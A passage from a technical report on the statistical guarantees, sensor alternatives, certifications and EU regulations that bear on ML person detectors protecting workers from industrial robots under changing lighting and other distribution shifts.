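Barber and colleagues also have a method for changes whose exact form is unknown. Engineers choose a fixed weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, usually a higher one for recent cases. The loss of coverage is then at most

sum over all calibration cases of wᵢ × dᵢ / (1 + total weight)

where dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the data changes if case i and the new case trade places. For independent cases, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of the two cases. The result holds for any data, but it is useful only if someone has reason to believe that the heavily weighted cases resemble the new one.

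For slow drift, such as that caused by an ageing lamp, each case might count for 99% as much as the one after it. If the distribution moves by at most ε from one case to the next, the loss is at most 2ε / (1 − 0.99). With ε at 0.01%, the loss is at most two percentage points.

Barber and colleagues tested the method on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, collected over two and a half years, with a target of 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the true values, and the weighted version covered 89.0% with intervals about 7% wider. When they shuffled the records into random order, which removed the drift, the ordinary method covered 89.9%. Drift therefore caused most of the loss in coverage, and weighting recovered most of it.

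A robot's safety target is much harder to reach this way. The weights in the lamp example add up to only about 99, equivalent to 99 calibration cases, so no finite sphere can guarantee more than 99% coverage. To reach 99.99% coverage, each case must have at least 99.99% of the weight of the next. Old data then stay influential for so long that the distribution can shift by no more than five parts in a billion per case if the loss of coverage is to stay below 0.01 percentage points, and nobody could verify that for a factory.

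Sudden changes are also a problem. If a lamp fails and k cases have arrived since, the loss with the 99% weights is at most 0.99 to the power of k. This upper bound is 0.7% after 500 cases, but it is 100% for the first worker who walks into the dark aisle, so that person has no guaranteed protection. Barber and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee coverage for a new distribution that is nothing like the old one without further assumptions.

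### Adjusting after each failure

An adaptive method does not need to know anything about the change beforehand. It corrects itself as results come in. The version in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), by Gibbs and Candès, updates the failure level it uses after every case:

new level = old level + γ × (α − err)

Here α is the target, γ is a step size, and err is 1 if the prediction set failed and 0 if it contained the truth. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, each success raises the level by 0.1 percentage points, which makes the next sphere slightly smaller. Each failure lowers it by 0.9 points, which makes the next sphere larger.

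Nine successes therefore offset the effect of one failure on the level. If the level falls below zero, the sphere becomes infinite and cannot fail. If it rises above 100%, the sphere is empty and must fail. The level therefore stays close to the range from 0 to 100%, which keeps the long-run ratio of successes to failures near nine to one. After T cases, the share of failures differs from the target by at most (1 + γ) / (γ × T), whatever the data. For 10,000 cases and a step size of 0.01, this limit is about one percentage point.

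The guarantee applies to a long-run average, so failures can still bunch together. A system that fails in every case for one hour and never in the next nine meets a 10% target exactly. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) object to adaptive methods in *When Environments Shift* because an average over time does not make a robot safe at each moment.

A second difficulty is that the method needs feedback after each prediction on whether the person was really inside the sphere. For a forecast of movement, the cameras can often provide this a fraction of a second later by locating the wrist again. But if the detector misses the person altogether, there is no position to compare, and if the software then records a success, the spheres shrink while the person is still there. Even perfect feedback would be slow at a target of 0.01%, because the only evidence that the spheres are too small comes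 from the failures the method is supposed to prevent.

Newer versions respond faster. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), provides bounds over shorter periods without needing to know the size of the shift in advance, but turning these into statements about coverage requires a smoothness assumption. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) is designed to adapt even faster, but its coverage theorem again applies only over the long run.

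### Preparing for a range of distributions

Engineers can instead make the prediction sets large enough for every distribution within a chosen distance r of the calibration data. Rahaman and colleagues write the enlarged radius as

C_robust = C + Δ(r)

where C is the ordinary conformal radius and Δ(r) is the extra margin. Its size depends on how the engineers measure distance. With total variation, they aim for a stricter level from the start. To keep failures below 10% after a shift of 5%, they calibrate for 5%. With a target of 0.01% and a possible shift of 1%, this cannot work, because no level is strict enough.

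Another measure, the ∞-Wasserstein distance, limits how far each error can move. If dim light adds at most 5 centimetres to any error, the engineers add 5 centimetres to the radius, and the original coverage holds at any target. But this is a strong assumption, which fails if glare occasionally makes the system mistake a coat stand for the worker, since that error may be several metres.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses a third kind of distance, called an f-divergence, to enlarge its prediction sets. If the worst outcome in the enlarged set would violate the written safety rule, the controller triggers an override. Here too, somebody has to decide how large a shift the set should allow for.

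Rahaman and colleagues concede that nobody can know r without prior knowledge. They reduce the margin by using an observable quantity, such as traffic density or visibility, to predict how the errors will change. A generative model learns the errors that occur at different values of this quantity. During operation, the robot measures the current value, generates artificial calibration errors for it, and adds a margin for the model's inaccuracy. In a robot cell, the quantity could be a light sensor's reading.

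In a simulated test, a vehicle had to avoid two moving obstacles in a two-lane corridor. The target was 90% coverage in ten environments with progressively larger shifts, including five that the generative model had not encountered in training. When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, fixed calibration data led to frequent safety violations, and artificial data without a margin led to some. With the margin, there were almost no safety violations, and coverage stayed at 90% in all ten environments. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even for the methods that fell short of the coverage target.

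The unfamiliar environments lay between or next to those in the training data, so the test does not show what happens with a new kind of disturbance. It also used no cameras or real robot. Generating the artificial errors raised the computing time per step from about 42 milliseconds to as much as half a second.

### Changes that the robot causes itself

A robot can leave its calibration distribution even if the lighting stays the same. Suppose engineers record images while a mobile robot drives down the middle of an aisle, then enlarge its safety margins based on those recordings. With larger margins, the robot drives closer to the wall, where it views the same obstacles from angles that were rare in the recordings. If the engineers record new images and readjust the margins, the route changes again.

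Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, call this closed-loop distribution shift. Their solution is to calibrate for whole rooms instead of single images:

1. They simulated 400 rooms, each 8 metres square, with one to five chairs in random places.
2. In each room, they ran an existing detector from 2,000 fixed positions. For every position, they compared its predicted boxes with the true boxes around the visible chairs.
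3. They found the smallest amount by which the predicted boxes had to grow to enclose the chairs from all 2,000 positions. This gave one number for each room, set by the worst view.
4. They applied conformal prediction to the 400 numbers. To be safe in 85% of new rooms, with 99% confidence in the calibration itself, they had to extend every box by 0.75 metres on each side.

The route no longer matters, because the number for each room already includes the worst of the sampled views. The calibration therefore still covers what a robot sees if it changes its path. A comparison method that averaged errors over positions gave a margin of just 0.05 metres, but that average hides the few bad views a robot might meet on a new route.

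A margin of 0.75 metres could easily block the robot's way. To recover space, the software compares the boxes from successive positions and treats only their overlap as occupied. In a room where the guarantee holds, the overlap still contains the visible chairs, because every enlarged set of boxes contains them. The same method would be risky with a guarantee for single images, since one bad image could cause part of a chair to be treated as free space.

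In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot with the averaged margin collided in 14% and at some point treated part of a chair as free space in 54%. With the worst-view margin, it did neither. Dixit and colleagues then changed the planner to put ten times as much weight on the remaining distance to the goal. With the averaged margin, the robot now treated occupied space as free in 64% of rooms, although it collided in only 2%. With the worst-view margin, it treated occupied space as free in 2% of rooms and still had no collisions.

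They also tested a four-legged robot in 30 real arrangements of four to eight chairs. With their method, the robot avoided collisions in 90% of trials. With the averaged method, it misjudged free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. The difference is convincing, but 30 trials are too few to check the 85% figure, because a robot that failed in 20% of rooms would still do at least this well about one time in eight.

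Dixit and colleagues assume that new rooms come from the same distribution as the 400 calibration rooms. The guarantee covers new arrangements and viewpoints, but if the simulated rooms contain no glare, it covers a sunlit room no better than the methods above do. The real-world test already departed somewhat from this assumption, because its rooms had more chairs than the simulated ones. The chairs also stay still, and the paper leaves moving people to future work. Raising the guarantee from 85% to 99.99% would take at least 9,999 calibration rooms, and the margin would have to be large enough for nearly the worst of them.

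People add another loop because they react to the robot. In Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues' *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), the running example is a car near a pedestrian. Data from pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car do not describe how they cross when it accelerates. The proposed method starts with a radius large enough to be safe, runs the robot, and measures how far people really strayed from their predicted paths. Before each change of policy, it adds a margin:

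new radius ≥ measured radius + β × change in policy

The constant β is an upper bound on how strongly people respond to a change in the robot's commands. For example, the measured radius might be 40 centimetres and β might be 0.5 metres for each metre per second. If the new policy makes the robot 0.1 metres per second faster, the margin is 5 centimetres. After the change, the engineers collect new data and repeat the process.

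This allows a plant to speed up a robot in small, checked steps. But instead of assuming exchangeability, it assumes a limit on how strongly people react, and somebody has to estimate that limit. A worker who jumps back when an arm starts moving may react far more strongly than the small change in speed would suggest. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues demonstrate the method on a car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter, not on people in a factory.

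### What is a probabilistic guarantee worth?

One argument for quantified guarantees is that their assumptions are explicit. An engineer who knows that glare was absent from calibration can calculate the hundredfold increase and decide what to measure next. An assurance that the system "works in normal conditions" does not allow that calculation. Barber and colleagues add that rough knowledge, such as knowing that conditions drift slowly but not how fast, can be enough to choose sensible weights.

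The objection to these guarantees is that people remember the number more easily than the assumptions behind it. A 99.99% guarantee for one hall in June may end up in the documents for another hall in December. The calculations above also show that these methods need the most precise knowledge of the environment when the permitted failure probability is smallest, so they are much more convincing at 90% than at the levels needed to protect people from a robot arm.

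Physical worst-case bounds, such as the ISO 13855 motion model, avoid part of this problem. Under that model's limit of 2 metres a second, a hand can move at most 80 centimetres in 0.4 seconds, whatever the lighting. The bound does not depend on how well a set of images represents the workplace. However, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues regard planning for every permissible movement as overly conservative, because it keeps robots slow or far from people.

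The bound is also calculated from a measured position, so it doesn't cover a person the sensor has missed. Errors in the measured starting positions probably explain why a few joints fell outside even the ISO model's spheres in the tests by Thumm and colleagues. A stumbling worker can exceed a limit on human speed, but the limit is still easier to defend than an estimate of how often glare occurs, because it changes much less from one plant to the next.

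Others want the number to be one piece of evidence in an assurance case, which is an argument for why a system is safe enough, with support for each step. In a 2023 paper on uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine learning, Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd concluded that a sound case needs both quantitative evidence and qualitative argument, and that engineers should keep refining it after the system enters use. For the cell with glare, engineers would cite the 1.01% limit. They would also explain why glare should stay below 1% of encounters, perhaps because the windows have blinds, and state who checks that the blinds still work.

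An assurance case lets reviewers see and challenge its weakest assumption. The uncertainty remains, though, and two reviewers may disagree about how much confidence a set of window blinds justifies. The value of the case also depends on how completely it lists what could go wrong.

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues made a more ambitious proposal, which they called "guaranteed safe AI". They want an AI system to come with a mathematical model of its environment, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The model may include probabilities and uncertainty. In an essay the same year, Andrew Dickson objected that a proof applies to a system of symbols, not to the physical world, and that many real situations cannot be modeled precisely enough for the proof to carry over.

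In a robot cell, both have a point, because some parts of the model are much easier to test than others. Engineers can measure how quickly an arm brakes with its heaviest load, and repeat the measurement after every repair. They have no comparable test for a model of the loads, clothing and light that the cameras will record next year, so a proof that relies on such a model is no more certain than the operational profile behind it.

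## What protects people when the classifier is wrong, and what do safety rules accept?

Engineers will never know the operational profile exactly, so they also have to design for cases when the classifier misses someone. The robot's behavior when it receives no signal is an important part of that design. A robot that stops only when software detects a person will keep moving after every miss, whereas one that moves only while a sensor confirms that the area is clear will stop if the sensor breaks or an unfamiliar object appears.

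In *Monitoring RAS operation*, part of the University of York's guidance on autonomous systems, Wang, Wang and colleagues describe a system that relies on detecting a person. A camera above a shared workspace feeds a Mask R-CNN network, which draws one rectangle around the operator and another around the robot. The system rates the situation safe if the rectangles don't overlap, potentially dangerous if they overlap by up to 10 pixels, and dangerous if they overlap by more, so that the robot can slow down or the operator can get a warning.

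The system discards every classification with a confidence score below 80%. If it discards the operator's, the robot's rectangle has nothing to overlap, and the rule rates the situation as safe. Wang and colleagues point out that later frames can make up for a miss in one image. As with the nine-frame rule, that works only if the misses are scattered.

They also enlarge the rectangles to allow for errors in the camera's calibration. These errors had a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, so a 15-centimetre margin should cover 99.7% of them. Someone walking at 1.6 metres a second crosses that margin in less than a tenth of a second, which leaves hardly any time for braking.

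The test cell had one operator, one robot and one Kinect camera. The researchers trained the network on 24,021 images and tested it on another 8,007. According to one passage, half of all these images were simulated, but another gives the number of real images as only 3,000. The pictures of people came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, few of which show anyone from directly above. The guidance gives examples of successful detections but no miss rate, and it includes no test in dim light or with a hidden operator. Wang and colleagues state that the approach "is not yet certified for industrial use" and should not be a robot's only safety system.

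### A line of light on the floor

*Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (Shih, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robot, tested with General Motors, that uses the opposite principle. A laser on the robot projects a red stripe onto the floor about half a metre away. A camera checks the stripe 50 times a second, and a gap of more than about 5 millimetres triggers a warning.

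The method does not need to classify objects, because a shoe, a box and a knee in unfamiliar overalls all interrupt the laser stripe. The camera should also detect a gap if the laser fails or sunlight washes out part of the stripe. Shih and colleagues did not test those faults, but in principle each would cause a needless stop instead of a missed person.

Under standard laboratory lighting, the system detected every medium-sized and large object, including parts of the human body, in four orientations. A box's shadow beside the stripe caused no false alarm. The system missed rubber bands and narrow zip ties in fewer than 5% of trials. Shih and colleagues don't give the number of trials.

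Stopping for every harmless object, such as a dropped glove, would slow the robot's work, so Shih and colleagues added two ways of ignoring such objects. The first estimates an object's height from how far the stripe shifts in the camera's image. In seven examples, the typical error was 17.8 millimetres, usually an overestimate. The robot's rules let it drive over small tools and packaging less than 50 millimetres high. But a hand lying flat on the floor may be only 30 millimetres high, and a robot that went by height alone could treat it as debris. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't reliably distinguish a hand from a small tool of similar height.

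The other addition is a YOLOv5 detector that classifies the objects. For training and testing, the researchers cut 70 items out of photographs taken under five kinds of lighting and pasted them onto pictures of floors. The detector reached a mean average precision of 100% on these artificial images. In the results by category, recall was between 82% and 92% for ten kinds of object, from bolts to Allen keys, but people were not among them. An example picture shows a correctly detected foot, but the researchers report no miss rate for people.

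The smart-glasses detector described earlier scored above 95 on artificial images and 20 on real ones, so the 100% is weak evidence of how well the classifier would work on a factory floor. Shih and colleagues list low light and untrained categories among the detector's limitations. The laser stripe did not have these weaknesses in the same form, but adding the classifier to reduce the number of stops brought them back.

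### Letting a classifier cancel a stop

Kurzidem and colleagues write that conventional safety measures often restrict autonomous machines too much. Blaxtair, which sells AI cameras, says in *Autonomous Forklift Safety* that ultrasonic and radar sensors cause needless slowdowns and emergency stops because they can't tell people from objects. Fixed robots face the same trade-off. In the earlier palletising example, stopping for every vehicle took up ten minutes an hour.

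Suppose the cell has a laser scanner that fails to register one person in a million, and a camera whose classifier labels one person in 1,000 as a vehicle. Both rates are invented and count encounters. How safe the pair is depends on which device can overrule the other:

| Arrangement | People for whom the robot does not stop in time, per million | Time lost to vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner alone | 1 | 10 minutes |
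| Either device can stop the robot | At most 1 | 10 minutes, plus the camera's false alarms |
| Classifier can cancel any stop by the scanner | About 1,000 | Almost none |
| Classifier can cancel a stop only in an outer zone | 1 | 2 minutes |

In the third arrangement, the robot is only as safe as the classifier, even if the scanner has an excellent safety certificate. In the last arrangement, 6 of the 30 vehicles an hour are assumed to enter the inner zone, where the scanner always stops the robot. That zone has to be large enough for the arm to brake from full speed.

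A plant may not need a classifier to recognise its own vehicles if they transmit their positions. The robot can then ignore an object at a reported position and stop for everything else. Someone riding on a vehicle or walking close beside it would still need protection.

### Which failures other measures remove

Laser scanners, time-of-flight cameras (depth cameras that time reflected infrared light), ultrasonic sensors and radar all send out their own signal, so they work when the lamps fail. None of them removes every weakness of a colour camera:

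| Measure | Camera failures it avoids | Failures it shares | Cost in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner that stops for any object | Darkness, flicker, shadows, unfamiliar clothing | People behind solid objects | A stop for every vehicle or stray carton, and false stops in steam or dust |
| Time-of-flight camera | Darkness, flicker, shadows | People behind solid objects, strong sun, dirt on the lens | Similar to a scanner, plus stops for gaps in the depth image |
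| Ultrasonic sensor | Darkness, glare, flicker, shadows | People behind solid objects | Stops for any object, and for stray echoes |
| Radar | Darkness, glare, smoke, some thin covers | People behind metal | False stops from reflections and moving machinery |
| Motion detection with a camera | Unfamiliar clothing and posture | Darkness, glare, occlusion | Stops when the light changes or a load moves |
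| Fixed lighting | Dim areas, moving shadows, flicker | Occlusion, posture, clothing, steam | Few stops, mainly when a lamp fails |
| Lower robot speed | None, but a miss does less harm | None, if the speed is always low | Longer work cycles |

A scanner can't measure what is behind a crate, but it does detect the crate. If the robot stops for anything new in its zone, somebody has to look at the crate before work continues. A common type of scanner measures only one flat plane, often at shin height, so it can miss a hand on the floor or an upper body leaning in above it. Shih and colleagues note that laser and ultrasonic sensors often miss small objects near a mobile robot's base.

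Soft clothing absorbs part of an ultrasonic pulse and weakens the echo. Short-wavelength radar passes through thin cardboard and many plastics, but metal reflects it, so it might detect someone behind a stack of empty cartons but not behind a steel cabinet. Radar can also detect the few millimetres a person's chest moves in breathing, though a vibrating machine nearby makes this harder.

Camera-based motion detection can miss people who stay still. It can also miss a worker directly behind the robot's arm, because the software has to ignore the part of the picture where the arm moves. When a lamp goes out, the whole picture changes and the robot stops, which is unnecessary but safe. Once the picture stops changing, however, the camera may not detect even a moving person in the dark.

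Fixed lighting prevents some of the changes that would otherwise affect the detector. Engineers can shade the windows and mount lamps on the cell, or use infrared lamps with a camera filter that blocks most other light. A light sensor can stop the robot if a lamp fails.

Running the arm more slowly reduces the risk to people even if every sensor misses them. Halving its speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter and gives people more time to move away. If a work cycle takes 12 seconds and the arm moves for 8 of them, halving its speed lengthens the cycle to 20 seconds and cuts output from 300 cycles an hour to 180. If the arm slows only when an out-of-distribution monitor raises an alarm, say 6% of the time, output falls by about 7 cycles an hour, but people's safety then depends on the monitor.

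Very low speed limits make a robot too slow to be practical. At Bricher and Müller's limit of 50 millimetres a second near the head, an arm would take 20 seconds to move one metre. A slow arm can also crush someone against a fixed surface if it keeps pushing, so a low speed limit must be combined with a limit on force.

### What the products of 2026 are certified for

Some products already let robots work without fences, and their makers advertise both the AI and the safety certificates. The certificates often don't cover the part that uses machine learning. Besides performance levels, they may state a safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4 in the standard IEC 61508. SIL 2 corresponds roughly to performance level d.

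Mantis Robotics (2026) calls its MR-1 the first fenceless, high-speed industrial arm certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849. It says all the arm's safety features meet performance level d and that SGS Fimko, a Finnish certification company, issued the certificate. The arm can move at up to 10 metres a second, which would take it across its 90-centimetre reach in under a tenth of a second. According to Mantis, it adjusts its speed using "range-based object detection". The company markets this as "Physical AI" but doesn't claim that the certificate covers telling a person from a box, which an arm doesn't need to do if it slows for any object.

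The Norwegian company Sonair makes a similar case with ultrasound. All About Industries' *Sonair unveils world's first safety-certified 3D ultrasonic sensor for robots* reports that the sensor is rated SIL 2 and performance level d, with fewer than 1.5 dangerous failures in ten million hours. The testing company exida certified the sensor, and Sonair now sells it. A figure like this normally covers faults in the device, not how often a working sensor fails to register someone in thick, sound-absorbing clothing.

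Algorized (2026) and the robot maker KUKA announced a system that uses radar and a learned model to distinguish people from robots and other objects. They claim that it works in smoke, in darkness and through partial obstacles, and that it detects a motionless operator by breathing and heartbeat. Cameras do worst in these conditions, but the announcement contains no miss rates. It mentions a SIL 2 certificate, which is for the Texas Instruments radar sensor; Algorized claims none for its model. Distribution shift can also affect a model that interprets radar echoes, for example if the system is moved from an open hall to one full of steel racks.

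The chipmaker NVIDIA reports that Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer and Halos software into its system for detecting people. The computer contains a separate safety processor with its own power supply and clock, and thousands of mechanisms that check the main chip for faults. NVIDIA also offers a design that adds cameras around the worksite. These could cover areas the robot's cameras can't see, but they would have the same problems with light.

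NVIDIA's safety claims cover the hardware, the operating system and the communication between them. A computer with these protections can detect that a memory cell has flipped or a calculation has stalled, but not that the neural network has missed a worker.

As of October 2026, no company appears to have published a certificate for a learned classifier that protects people from an industrial robot, though one may exist, since companies don't have to publish them. Research projects still treat certification as a goal. Fraunhofer IKS describes the camera system in PROTECT as a prototype, and a project at RPTU, a German university, plans to develop a certification procedure for humanoid robots that work beside people.

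### Standards for sensors and for AI

Part of the reason is that the older sensor standards rely on tests that do not suit a learned detector. The IEC 61496 series covers devices that detect people without contact, such as light curtains and laser scanners, and has parts for some vision-based devices. Under these standards, a light curtain with a detection capability of 30 millimetres must detect an opaque rod of that thickness anywhere in its field. The test uses the rod to represent any arm that might reach through.

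The series also includes tests with interfering light, such as light from incandescent and fluorescent lamps. The device must keep working normally under milder interference. Under stronger interference it may stop the machine, but it must not fail in a way that leaves people unprotected.

No single test piece could represent people in tests of a learned detector. Whether the detector finds a mannequin depends on the mannequin's clothes and posture, the background and the training images, so finding one mannequin does not imply that it will find another of the same size. Engineers therefore have to replace the test rod with a large sample of situations, and they again need to know how often each situation occurs.

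The technical specification IEC TS 62998-1 is broader, applying to safety-related sensors and combinations of sensors that the product standards do not fully cover. It requires manufacturers to consider how the environment affects detection and to specify the limits within which the sensor can protect people. Like an operational design domain, these limits can include the permitted levels of light or dust, but not how often those levels occur in a particular plant.

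ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the complete application, including the surrounding workplace. According to SICK's *More safety for humans and machines*, the 2025 edition requires a more precise description of safety-related functions, evidence that they work, and a clear justification for any deviation. SICK, which sells safety sensors, recommends pre-certified components to smaller companies. This suits its business but is also sensible advice for a firm without its own safety laboratory.

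Guidance specific to AI is less settled. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is a technical report, so it informs engineers but sets no requirements. It discusses AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing safety functions, and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. Only the third approach avoids having to prove how well a network performs. An example is a scanner that can stop an AI-controlled arm regardless of the classifier's output.

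A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further. Its first part sets out requirements for the methods, processes and architectures of AI in safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. The series is unfinished. Part 3, which will contain examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Person Detection* notes that existing standards mostly hold AI to the same requirements as ordinary software, with little guidance on suitable models or on metrics for judging their safety.

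### What EU law will require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Certificates issued under the directive, such as the one for Sonair's sensor, remain valid until they expire. The regulation sets a stricter procedure for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and for machines with such systems built in. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an independent body must assess both.

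It is disputed whether "self-evolving" includes a classifier that learns before sale and never changes afterwards. Cristal Standards (2025), a commercial guide with no legal force, interprets the phrase to cover learning during training as well as learning in use. But the regulation requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, which fits a narrower reading that includes only systems that keep changing.

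The dispute may matter less in practice than it seems, because a camera system with a fixed classifier would still be a protective device for detecting people, which the regulation places on another list. Manufacturers can assess products on that list themselves only if they follow harmonised standards (which the EU recognises as a way to meet the law) that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that no such standards on AI are available yet under the regulation. An independent assessment will therefore probably be necessary on either reading.

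The regulation sets no permitted miss rate. It requires control systems to withstand "intended and unintended external influences" where the circumstances and risks call for it, and errors in their logic must not lead to hazardous situations. A failed lamp or a sunlit door plausibly counts as an external influence. Another clause requires a machine to have built-in lighting if the lack of it would probably cause a risk despite normal light in the room. This clause seems intended for human operators, but it also supports fitting lamps to a cell that depends on a camera.

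Safety rules do not allow a machine to change its own settings, even while learning, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. This would restrict the adaptive conformal methods described earlier, because they shrink the protected space after each success. A manufacturer could set a minimum size for this space, but would then have to justify that minimum for every condition in which the robot works.

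For self-evolving systems, the regulation also requires records of safety-related decisions to be kept for one year. These records could show how often the light changed or the monitor raised an alarm. But the regulation requires them only so that the manufacturer can prove compliance when an authority asks, and a plant may not be able to get them for its operational profile.

The European Union also changed how its AI Act treats machinery, in an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026. Previously, a person detector in a machine could have come under the detailed requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Now only a few provisions of the AI Act apply to it directly, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own harmonised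 standards for AI, manufacturers can demonstrate compliance using those recognised under the AI Act.

The AI Act has a requirement that bears directly on distribution shift: training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, and must reflect the setting in which people will use it. If the Commission carries this over in full, machinery law will explicitly address the test distribution. EUROGIP cautions that the effect of the change depends on what the Commission writes. Manufacturers will have to work with the more general wording for about 18 months from January 2027.

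### Who has to justify the test distribution?

In October 2026, the German testing company TÜV SÜD announced an agreement with QuantPi, which makes software for testing AI systems. EU law allows TÜV SÜD to assess machines independently, and the companies want it to accept QuantPi's test results as evidence. They will start with AI in machines, including mobile and humanoid robots.

According to TÜV SÜD, QuantPi's software describes an AI system's behaviour "with statistical guarantees and defined confidence limits". The method is reproducible and doesn't need access to the model's internal values or its training data, so manufacturers can keep their data secret. This is useful because few established procedures produce test results that an assessor can use. A stated confidence limit is also more informative than a single benchmark score.

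Because the training data is secret, a tester can't check directly whether the test scenes are near copies of scenes the model was trained on. If they are, the model would score better on the test than it would on unfamiliar scenes.

Confidence limits also do not account for error from testing with the wrong mix of conditions, as with the packing cell tested in early summer. TÜV SÜD acknowledges that the environments where such robots work are difficult to model and test fully. Its announcement does not specify who will choose and weight the test scenes.

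The Machinery Regulation places the main responsibility on the manufacturer, which must assess the risks of the machine's intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. If sensor data control an autonomous machine's safety-related operations, the technical documentation must also describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities, limitations, data and testing. An independent assessor then judges whether the design is adequate, and could reject a test without glare if the machine will stand beside a window. However, the manufacturer chooses the assessor and has a commercial interest in a mix of test conditions that makes the detector look good.

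A manufacturer that sells to a hundred plants also can't know when each one cleans with steam or where the evening sun comes in. The plants know this or can find out, but they usually have no say in the test. The manufacturer could help by publishing a separate miss rate for each condition instead of one average. Each plant could then weight these rates by how often each condition occurs there. A plant that hasn't measured this would have to plan for the worst condition, such as the packing cell's 20% miss rate in glare, so it would need a scanner or a fence that works without the classifier.
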